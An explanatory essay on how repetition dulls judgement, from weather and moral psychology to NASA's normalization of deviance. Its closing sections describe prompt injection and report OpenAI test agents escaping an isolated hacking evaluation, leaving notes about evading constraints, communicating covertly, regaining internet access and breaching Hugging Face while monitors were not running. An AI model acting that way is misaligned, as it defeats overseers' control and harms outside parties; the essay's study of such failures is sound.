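*A social Beaufort scale to detect high winds using language* (Weaver, Williams and Arthur, 2021) found that people also judge weather by what is usual where they live. The researchers matched about 84,000 British tweets mentioning wind to readings from nearby weather stations. People described the same wind speed as stronger or weaker depending on the typical wind in their area. A wind that would seem fierce in London might pass without comment in north-west Scotland, where strong winds are frequent.

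Young and colleagues studied reactions to temperature using 401,160 British tweets from 2021 that contained the word "weather". They scored how positive each tweet was and expressed each day's temperature as the number of standard deviations above or below the local average for the previous ten years. Northerners and southerners reacted differently to the same temperature. When the researchers put both temperature and mood on local scales, the two regions' curves nearly coincided, and the correlation between them rose from 0.78 to 0.93. People in both regions were happiest at about 1.5 standard deviations above their local average. They became negative above two standard deviations, which is about 22 °C in Glasgow and 28 °C in London.

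The British and American results may differ because the two analyses scored different tweets. The British one scored opinions about the weather itself, which naturally depend on expectations, so Londoners can be content at a temperature that makes Glaswegians complain. The American one, which found that mood does not adjust, scored tweets about everything else. People in different cities have also had generations to adapt their houses, clothes and attitudes to the local climate, whereas Moore and colleagues looked back only fifteen years. It is quite possible that people eventually adapt to a hotter climate, but that this takes much longer than it takes them to stop talking about the heat.

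Comparing places cannot show how fast anyone's baseline moves. Young and colleagues chose their ten-year average in advance, did not test it against a shorter one, and said they lacked a long enough series of tweets to study change over time. They also cite a 2022 study of public transit agencies by Zhang, which they say found that extreme weather events become less notable as they become more frequent. Transit managers have to deal with such events at work, so if the effect holds among them, it extends beyond casual remarks on social media.

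Although Scopus lists 176 citations of Moore and colleagues, nobody appears to have repeated their analysis on newer tweets or another platform by October 2026. Repeating it has become harder. Young and his co-authors note in *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* (2025), the published version of the British temperature study, that fewer than 1 per cent of tweets carry a location tag and that Twitter has since retired the academic service they had used to collect theirs. The five-year figure is therefore still based on one country, one platform and less than three years of posts.

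## How repetition changes judgements of wrongdoing

Research on the weather cannot show whether people condemn a wrong less when they meet it often, because nobody is to blame for a cold week. A newspaper reader may expect a bribery scandal every year and still think each one disgraceful.

Psychologists have good evidence that people judge a wrong slightly less harshly after reading about it several times. The evidence that people accept a wrong more readily when it grows by small steps is much weaker, because an attempt to replicate the best-known experiment failed. Research on what people mean by "normal" suggests that believing a wrong has become common may also make it seem more acceptable.

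### The moral repetition effect

The psychologist Daniel Effron uses the term "moral repetition effect" for the tendency to judge familiar misdeeds less harshly. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities. The misdeeds included everyday wrongs, business misconduct and the sharing of fake news. Participants rated misdeeds they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than new ones.

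In such laboratory experiments, only minutes passed between readings. People usually hear about a scandal over several days, among other news and messages from friends, which might give their anger time to recover. To test whether the effect persists under these conditions, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent headlines to people's phones for 15 days (*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, 2023).

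The participants were 607 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Five times a day they received a headline about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and earned five cents for replying with how interesting they found it. The researchers had replaced company names with descriptions such as "beverage company". Each participant received eight false headlines between one and 15 times, and true headlines filled the remaining slots. On the sixteenth day, participants rated these eight headlines and eight false ones they had never received, from 0 to 100, on how unethical the behaviour was, how angry it made them, how unusual it seemed and how true they thought the headline was. The researchers rotated the headlines among participants so that the familiar ones did not describe worse or milder behaviour than the new ones.

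On average, participants rated the familiar wrongs at 79.40 for unethicality and the new ones at 80.85. The standardised effect, which is the average difference divided by how much it varied between participants, was 0.12. That is about half the effect in laboratory experiments with similar headlines. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 per cent of people would rate familiar wrongs more leniently than new ones, and the rest would rate them more harshly.

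The difference is small but unlikely to be an accident, because Pillai and colleagues registered their prediction in advance and a difference of this size would rarely arise by chance. Only three participants guessed that the study concerned repetition and moral judgement, and another 14 mentioned desensitization or changing feelings, so few can have been trying to give the expected answer.

Each further reading made less difference than the one before. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the ratings:

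change in unethicality rating = −0.80 × ln(number of readings)

The rating falls with the logarithm of the number of readings, so each doubling lowers it by about 0.55 points. Going from one reading to two has the same effect as going from eight to 16. Sixteen readings, counting the one in the final survey, lower the rating by about 2.2 points. If the curve continued indefinitely, which nobody has tested, a wrong rated 80 would take more than fifty doublings to reach the middle of the scale, so repeated headlines will not lead people to approve of cruelty to animals.

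### A weaker emotional response

Effron's explanation is that people become less angry about a misdeed as they read about it repeatedly, and that they judge it partly by how angry they feel. The anger may fade because of habituation, in which repeated exposure to a stimulus weakens the response to it, or because people find excuses for what they have read.

The field study supports this explanation. Participants felt less angry about familiar wrongs, and the angrier they were, the more unethical they rated the behaviour. The researchers estimated that reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points, about two thirds of the effect. Familiar wrongs also seemed less unusual, which accounted for another 0.25 points. These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which cannot establish what caused what, because people may feel less angry after deciding that a wrong is less serious.

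Effron's earlier experiments provide better evidence because he also instructed participants to rely on reason instead of emotion. The effect then disappeared, as it should if fading anger is the cause. This also suggests that people who have to apply written criteria, such as judges or safety inspectors, may be less prone to the effect. But Effron tested online participants and city residents, who had far less exposure than a professional who reads similar files every week for twenty years.

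### More believable, though less wrong

Participants also rated the headlines they had received, all of which were false, as truer than new headlines, with average ratings of 51.12 and 47.33. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and they had already found it with trivia statements.

Pillai and colleagues concluded that people may care less about a wrongdoing even as they become more likely to believe it happened, but the gain in belief was larger than the loss in condemnation. As a crude illustration, treating the truth rating as a probability and multiplying it by the unethicality rating gives 38.2 for new headlines (0.473 × 80.85) and 40.6 for familiar ones (0.511 × 79.40). By this measure, repetition left people slightly more concerned.

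If everyone already believes the reports of a harm, hearing them again cannot make them more credible and would only soften people's reaction. Repetition may therefore help a new and doubtful allegation to be taken seriously, then slightly weaken the reaction to it once it is common knowledge.

### Dishonesty in small steps

Effron's participants read about misdeeds that stayed the same, whereas in creeping normality the wrong grows. Jared Diamond's example of Easter Island could not test whether small steps make people more accepting. An experiment can test this by bringing two groups to the same end point, only one of them in small steps.

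In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) used photographs of a jar of pennies to compare gradual and abrupt increases in inflated estimates. Participants saw each photograph with an estimate of the jar's value that they believed might come from another participant, and they approved or rejected it. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates.

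The payments gave approvers a reason to overlook inflated estimates, just as auditors have a reason to overlook problems in a valued client's accounts. In the basic version, an approver earned 4 per cent of every estimate she approved and nothing for one she rejected. The computer checked one approval in ten and fined her $5 if the estimate was too inaccurate. Approving a $14 estimate thus earned 56 cents, against an average fine of 50 cents. Gino and Bazerman varied these incentives over four experiments and reported the following approval rates for the inflated estimates.

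| Experiment | Participants | Payment to approvers | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, risk of fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of approved estimates, risk of fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Share of approved estimates, risk of fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
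| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

The gap persisted when approvers had nothing to gain from approving, and even when they earned money for spotting inflated estimates. Gino and Bazerman inferred that the gap arose partly because people failed to notice the slow change. In the third experiment, the gradual group took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, compared with 7.4 for the other group. The gradual group also completed fewer word fragments afterwards with words such as "fraud" and "cheat".

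Taken at face value, the results would have provided the missing evidence for Diamond's claim that the size of the steps matters, but they would not have explained why. In the second experiment, participants also made their own estimates after the inflated ones. Those in the gradual group guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group, so some of them may have lost track of how much money a full jar contained, which is closer to a shifted baseline than to creeping normality.

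### A failed replication

The approval rates are no longer safe to rely on. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data.

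Harvard Business School's investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, according to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* in The Atlantic. The 2009 paper was not one of them. Gino still maintains her innocence, as the MIT Press book *Inside an Academic Scandal* acknowledges. A 2010 paper by the same pair and Lisa Shu reported that observers judge a decision's ethics partly by how it happens to turn out, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not find this in its main analysis.

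The four experiments cannot count as four confirmations, because a replication failed and a co-author, who does not have the raw data, has withdrawn his support. Diamond's claim about small steps is again a plausible conjecture, at least where people judge the conduct of others. The one failed replication does not prove that people notice gradual dishonesty as readily as sudden dishonesty.

Research on people's own conduct also gives mixed results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) proposed that small transgressions lead to larger ones through moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, a summary of this research, participants whose opportunities to cheat grew step by step cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. In four studies of bribery, however,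 people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it gradually, according to PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017).

The conflict may arise because a person who works up to a large bribe through smaller ones has to excuse wrongdoing several times, while someone who takes a sudden opportunity has to excuse it only once. These studies measured how people respond to temptation, but a bystander who tolerates a company's misconduct may gain nothing from it and may never have made a decision about it.

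### When the common seems normal

A wrong can also become more common even if no one hears the same story twice and no single offence gets worse. Whether this changes people's standards depends on how they decide what is normal. If "normal" meant only "usual", a commuter could say that late trains had become normal without conceding that lateness was any more acceptable.

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, found in four studies that people's sense of what is normal depends both on what they think happens and on what they think ought to happen. Their earlier conference paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality* (2015), describes this as a mixture of the average and the ideal, and found the same mixture in how people use adjectives of degree, the class that includes "tall".

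The simplest way to write such a mixture is as a weighted average, though the finding does not depend on this exact formula:

normal = w × average + (1 − w) × ideal

Here w is the weight, between zero and one, given to the average. Suppose a commuter takes 20 trains a month, thinks that none should be late and knows that four usually are. If w is one half, two late trains a month will seem normal to her. If the service then deteriorates until ten trains are usually late, five will seem normal. She will still think that no trains should be late, but a month with four late trains, which used to strike her as bad, will now strike her as rather good.

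A standard that includes an ideal does not catch up with repeated events while the ideal stays the same, unlike the temperature baseline of Moore and colleagues, which eventually catches up with steady warmth. Four late trains were two more than the commuter considered normal, and ten are five more. She should therefore be more dissatisfied than before, though less so than if she judged the service only against the timetable. For a recurring wrong to seem fully normal, people would also have to lower their idea of how things should be.

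Bear and Knobe's finding explains how a moral standard could shift as a behaviour becomes more common, but it does not show how far or how fast standards shift when a real harm spreads. Pillai and colleagues cite research by Lindström and others to support a more direct link, in which people infer that common behaviour is more moral. Participants in Pillai and colleagues' own research rated familiar wrongs as less unusual, although they had only read about the same events again. Heavy coverage of one scandal might therefore make such conduct seem widespread. However, Effron's laboratory experiments gave this explanation only mixed support, and in the field study it accounted for much less of the effect than anger did.

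Those studies are a poor test of frequency because they repeated reports of single events instead of showing participants many similar events. In *Caught in the normalisation trap*, a newspaper article about their research, Bear and Knobe write that people can understand that something is frequent without thinking it acceptable, but that this takes discipline. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues that scientists' reliance on the purely statistical average is surprising given how people ordinarily think, and looks to changes in nineteenth-century scientific practice to explain it.

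### From a repeated story to a repeated harm

The best evidence concerns people who read the same description of one misdeed several times. A recurring harm is a series of different events, often with different victims. Pillai and colleagues expect that varied descriptions of one wrongdoing would also desensitize people, but they have not tested this. A company's fifth oil spill is even less like their experiment. Readers learn from it that four earlier spills did not lead the company to fix the problem, which could make them judge the company more harshly.

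The headlines were about companies, so the effect is not confined to individual wrongdoers. But the companies were unnamed, and participants could not follow one firm's record or compare its promises with what it did next. None of the participants were victims or customers of the companies, and someone who has lost money to a fraud may not become calmer when they read about it again.

None of the experiments described here tested how people judge machines, and people may not think a machine can act unethically at all. If they blame the company that built or sold the machine, the findings about corporate wrongdoing are a reasonable guide. If they see the harm as a malfunction, they may judge it by how often they expect machines to fail, and fading outrage matters less because they felt little to begin with.

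The experiment also lasted only fifteen days, which is long for a psychology experiment but short compared with the years over which people stop commenting on unusual weather. Nobody knows whether the softening lasts for months or wears off once the headlines stop. Pillai and colleagues measured it on a single rating scale in a convenience sample of Americans. Ratings of wrongness measure acceptance more directly than counts of tweets do, but they don't show what people would vote for or refuse to buy.

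Even a lasting effect of this size might matter less than how many people hear the news. Pillai and colleagues suspect that a small softening could be important across millions of social media users. Effron points out, however, that outrage spreads as more people hear about a wrong, even though each person who hears about it repeatedly may become less outraged. A second reading lowers a rating of 80 by about half a point, while each new reader adds another person who thinks the wrong is serious. Public condemnation can therefore grow despite the moral repetition effect as long as a story is still reaching new people. Once nearly everyone has heard it, further coverage adds few new critics, and the softening is more likely to be noticeable.

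## How organisations come to accept recurring faults

In normalization of deviance, an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Written safety criteria let an engineer see that a measurement is out of range even when the fault no longer causes anger or fear, but the organisation can still widen the range it accepts.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging these seals. Vaughan concluded that managers had made a disastrous mistake through a series of decisions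 that each seemed reasonable at the time, and had not broken the rules or hidden what they knew, as many people assumed.

### How one decision leads to the next

Vaughan described a cycle. After a flight, engineers find damage that the design did not allow for. They acknowledge that it could be dangerous, analyse it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable, perhaps after a repair. When the shuttle next returns safely, they take this as evidence that the analysis was right. The next time they find damage, they compare it with what they have already accepted instead of with the original design, so slightly worse damage seems like a small step.

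In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan explained why those involved found the danger hard to see. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When damage was unusually severe, the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. Once damage appeared on most flights, it began to look normal for the shuttle.

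The first decision matters most because it sets a precedent. People who have publicly declared a fault safe find it harder to change their minds, and newcomers who object learn that this is how things are done. Vaughan also blamed what she called a culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had to keep to a launch schedule to get it. It halted flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

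### The O-ring record

The shuttle's boosters were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The original standard was therefore that the rings should not be damaged.

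A test in 1977, before the first flight, showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers did not think the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed as it was.

| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
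|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a main O-ring | Nobody raised it at the formal review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of two main O-rings | NASA accepted that erosion might recur, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches (2.3 mm) |
| 51-C, January 1985, at 53 °F (12 °C) | Soot had passed main O-rings, and heat had affected a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
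| 51-B, April 1985 | One main O-ring had lost 0.171 inches (4.3 mm) and never sealed; its backup had lost 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it each time |
| 61-A, 61-B and 61-C, October 1985 to January 1986 | Erosion or leaking gas on all three flights | Launches continued |
| 51-L (Challenger), January 1986, at 31 °F (−1 °C) | A joint between segments failed | Loss of the shuttle and crew |

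The most important change came after shuttle flight 41-B, when a set amount of O-ring erosion became acceptable, although none was supposed to happen. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. This left a margin of only about 5 per cent.

The damage on 51-B was nearly twice that amount. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, explained that the limit assumed the main ring had sealed, and this one had not. He imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until engineers resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. The Presidential Commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight. When one of its members suggested that NASA had raised its criteria as the damage grew, Mulloy agreed that it had in this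 case.

The damaged ring was in a joint at the rocket's nozzle, so NASA did not apply the constraint to the joints between segments, one of which later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

Some of the growing damage resulted from a deliberate choice. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty and later let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 per cent when NASA doubled the test pressure there, and to 88 per cent when it doubled the pressure again. NASA and Thiokol understood the connection, but they wanted to be sure that the test would reveal a ring that could not seal. The increase was less alarming to engineers who knew this,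 because they had a good explanation for it.

Of all the warnings, managers analysed cold weather worst. On the night before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for much colder weather than on any previous launch. Managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the flights without damage. With those included, damage had occurred on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability of damage on all four of the coldest flights would be less than 1 in 200.

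### Why the warnings did not reach the top

The people who made the final decision knew little of this history. They also did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53 °F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts.

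After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol concluded in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached the highest level of review, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. Information could be lost without anyone hiding it, because each level of review depended on the analysis of the level below and passed on its conclusions.

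In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close its open O-ring problems, although a team was still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the launch, someone marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system. Mulloy said this was an error and that he had meant to keep it open. Because the problem was listed as closed, the constraint did not come up at Challenger's review.

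The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which each survival encourages another try. Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that nobody had been playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She is probably right that the engineers didn't think they were gambling. But Feynman's criticism of their reasoning doesn't depend on what they believed, because a safe return did not show how close the seal had come to failing.

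### Columbia

In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and engineers had repeatedly judged it safe to continue. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam of about the same size. He said "We were comfortable with it" and doubted that the foam had caused the accident.

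The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared its evidence with Vaughan's findings on Challenger and found few differences. As with the O-rings, people took the safe return of flights with foam strikes as reassurance and came to treat the strikes as an ordinary maintenance issue. During Columbia's final mission, some engineers worried about the damage, but managers did not act on their concerns.

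Vaughan described how the reforms after Challenger had weakened. NASA hired more safety staff and later cut them to save money. It created a central safety office but did not give it the direct authority the Commission had demanded. Each successful mission strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made the cuts easier to justify. Many people at NASA thought the agency had changed so much since 1986 that the Challenger and Columbia accidents had nothing in common.

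Vaughan worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, so its conclusion is not an independent test of her theory. But the history of foam strikes and safe returns, which is the most important part of the parallel, does not depend on her.

### Why a lucky escape can lower caution

A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but did not, at least partly because of luck. An observer may notice only that it ended well and overlook how close it came to ending badly. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in a series of experiments with scenarios from space missions, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

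In one experiment, participants rated a manager whose spacecraft project had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each version, so only the outcome could explain differences in the ratings. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had caused no damage were more willing to take the risk.

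Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes a danger feel smaller even when people know that the odds are unchanged. If a forecaster has already told the driver the chance of damage, an earlier escape gives no reason to revise it, so this effect is different from learning. The experiments suggest that the precedents at NASA could have influenced even a newcomer with no past decision to defend. The experiments do not show how teams of specialists behave over several years, when they have test results and colleagues who disagree.

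In the real shuttle programme, nobody knew the true odds, so a safe flight did provide some evidence. But it provided less than people tend to think. Suppose a fault destroys the vehicle once in every 25 flights on average. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number the shuttle had completed before Challenger's last launch, is then:

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

If the fault destroys the vehicle only once in 100 flights, the chance of 24 safe flights is about 0.79. A run of 24 safe flights is therefore only about twice as likely with the smaller risk as with the larger one. NASA learned far more from the inspections after each flight, which showed how much of each ring had burned away.

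### Trusting AI because it worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in 2025. Companies increasingly let large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take actions with real consequences, although the models do not reliably follow instructions. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Rehberger argued that because things usually go well, companies become less careful or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time", and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

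In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the essay at length because it addressed a worry of his own. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of it causing real economic harm.

Rehberger's warning about past success is sound, and in one respect the record of an AI product is even less reassuring than the shuttle's, because attackers can choose when to strike. A product may have escaped attack only because it did not yet handle anything worth stealing, so its quiet first year is a poor guide to its second once a company connects it to customers' bank accounts. A failed attack may also leave no trace that anyone thinks to inspect, whereas NASA could recover most of its boosters and measure the damage.

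It is less clear that these companies are normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense. NASA had a written design standard, and its memos document its gradual retreat from it. Many AI products never had a comparable standard. A company that lets a model send emails without approval may have been taking a foolish risk from the first day rather than drifting into it. Showing drift would require evidence that the company once required human approval and then relaxed the rule because nothing went wrong. Rehberger described such a pattern across the industry, but the passages Willison quoted do not document it at any one company.

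### Warning signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep the test isolated from the internet.

The first account of earlier warnings came from anonymous sources in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Three people described notes that an agent had left, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. One person said monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests. Four people said the company ran so many fast evaluations at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Reuters could not establish whether the earlier incidents were linked to the break-in. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies"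 but did not identify them.

Fifteen state attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been "on notice of the risks" and that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They relied on the Reuters report for these warning signs, so their letter does not corroborate it, and they left out Reuters' caveat about the missing link.

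OpenAI's own account is better evidence because the company had access to the records and little reason to invent its own failures. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical report. The staff on call traced the activity to agents using the message board and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

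In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet. The intrusion at Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI said that the leaders who handled the July outage had not known about the message board or understood what communication between the agents meant. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The wording in the passage Axios quotes from the technical report is the milder "could have".

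These events resemble the shuttle's history in some ways. Staff saw behaviour that broke the company's own restrictions, judged that work could continue, and repaired the immediate fault before they understood the wider problem. What one team learned in May did not reach the people who needed it in July, much as the warning about cold weather never reached NASA's top officials.

But no published evidence shows that OpenAI staff took the central step in Vaughan's cycle, either by citing earlier harmless escapes as proof that escapes were safe or by raising the amount of unauthorised activity they would allow. About six weeks passed between the first observation and the break-in, compared with more than four years between the first damaged O-ring and the loss of Challenger. OpenAI's failure looks more like poor communication and a misjudged alert than a standard that was gradually loosened.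 Internal messages could change this assessment, and the attorneys general have asked the company to preserve them.

OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At NASA, by contrast, engineers who warned about the cold before Challenger's launch lacked enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When an organisation carries on unless someone can prove the danger, a fault that nobody fully understands can recur for years.

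### Hindsight and the faults that never mattered

Accident histories make warnings look clearer than they were. Challenger's O-rings stand out now because we know which part failed. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, said NASA kept very good records of anomalies but ran into a lot of them. Vaughan likewise noted that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission.

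Suppose an agency accepts 100 recurring faults over the years and one of them destroys a vehicle. Investigators will find memos in which engineers explained why that fault was tolerable. They would find similar memos about the other 99, but they have no reason to look. Their report will make it seem that accepting a fault reliably leads to disaster, although in this example it did so once in 100 cases. To measure the danger, researchers would have to track accepted faults from the start, including those that never caused harm. Researchers chose to study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, so those histories cannot show how often accepted faults lead to one.

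Vaughan told Times Higher Education that interviews after such a public accident would suffer from retrospection, so she spent years reading documents from the time before questioning the people involved. This protects her account against distorted memories, but not against the bias that comes from choosing a famous disaster to study.

The evidence on Challenger also includes specific predictions made before the accident. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his company's management that if the seal failure on 51-B happened in a joint between segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". A joint between segments did fail, and Challenger was destroyed. The case against OpenAI is weaker in this respect because outsiders cannot tell whether the alert of 27 June should have stood out. The company has not published how many similar alerts its staff received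 that spring, or how many came to nothing.

Organisations also have to accept some deviations. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and its engineers learned how it behaved by flying it. If they had grounded it after every surprise, it would rarely have flown. Some unexpected results show that the original standard was too strict, and an organisation that never relaxed a standard could not learn from them.

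NASA had calculated that an O-ring would erode by at most 0.090 inches. When one lost 0.171 inches, managers had good reason to doubt their understanding of the joint, but they found an explanation for the exception and kept flying. An organisation can reasonably relax a standard after learning why the old one was wrong. The safe return of the last flight is a poor reason to relax it, and so is an explanation that nobody has tested on the part whose failure is most likely to kill someone.

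### Accidents that no culture can prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a rival explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that the parts of some technologies interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off others, operators have no time to work out what is happening. Such systems will occasionally fail even with flawless management. Perrow therefore recommended redesigning some technologies and abandoning others.

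His theory fits Challenger poorly. The accident began with a single part that engineers had identified years earlier as a possible cause of catastrophe, and managers had time to postpone the launch. Vaughan's account explains much better why they went ahead.

OpenAI's case is more mixed. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that such failures are essentially inevitable as technology becomes more complicated. The agents did combine several flaws that nobody had known about, and agents working on separate tasks shared what they found. It would have been hard to foresee exactly how they would get out.

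However, preventing the break-in may not have required such foresight. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors. Even so, an accident that ordinary precautions would probably have stopped is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, however complicated the events were.

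The two theories also lead to different remedies. If Vaughan is right, an organisation can reduce the danger by making its safety staff independent and getting bad news to the people in charge. Perrow's theory implies that such reforms will help only up to a point. Vaughan herself noted that greater complexity makes mistakes more likely and that some of NASA's changes after Challenger had unintended effects. For AI agents, redesign would mean giving them fewer connections to other systems, so that a failure of judgement by the staff on call would matter less.

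The Foundation for American Innovation draws a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow did. It argues that society may reasonably decide to live with some accidents, and that accidents people can understand are valuable because they prompt improvements. Its example is the Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet. Within weeks, the United States announced a national team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The team began with four part-time workers, and the international network that grew around it took more than a decade to build. Such lessons can also be lost. NASA rewrote its procedures after the Challenger accident, but the Columbia accident still happened 17 years after Challenger.

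## When repetition dulls a reaction and when it sharpens it

Repetition can weaken a person's reaction to something or strengthen it. Someone who moves next to a railway line may hardly hear the trains after a month, but grow more annoyed every night by a neighbour's barking dog. Psychologists call the weakening habituation and the strengthening sensitization. Habituation may also be why people grow less angry about familiar misdeeds.

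Researchers have studied how repetition dulls or sharpens reactions mostly in simple cases, such as flinching at a noise or pulling away from a touch. According to the review *Habituation to pain*, they call a weakened reaction habituation only if the senses and muscles still work normally. For example, a man who stops flinching at a noise because it has deafened him has not habituated to it.

### Two processes at once

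In 1970 Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed that a repeated stimulus sets off both habituation and sensitization, and that the two compete. In their dual-process theory, the stimulus acts along two routes. One leads directly to the response and weakens with each repetition. The other runs through what they called a state system, which governs the animal's arousal and readiness to respond. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* notes that in some animals a gentle touch produces habituation, while a forceful touch or an electric shock produces sensitization.

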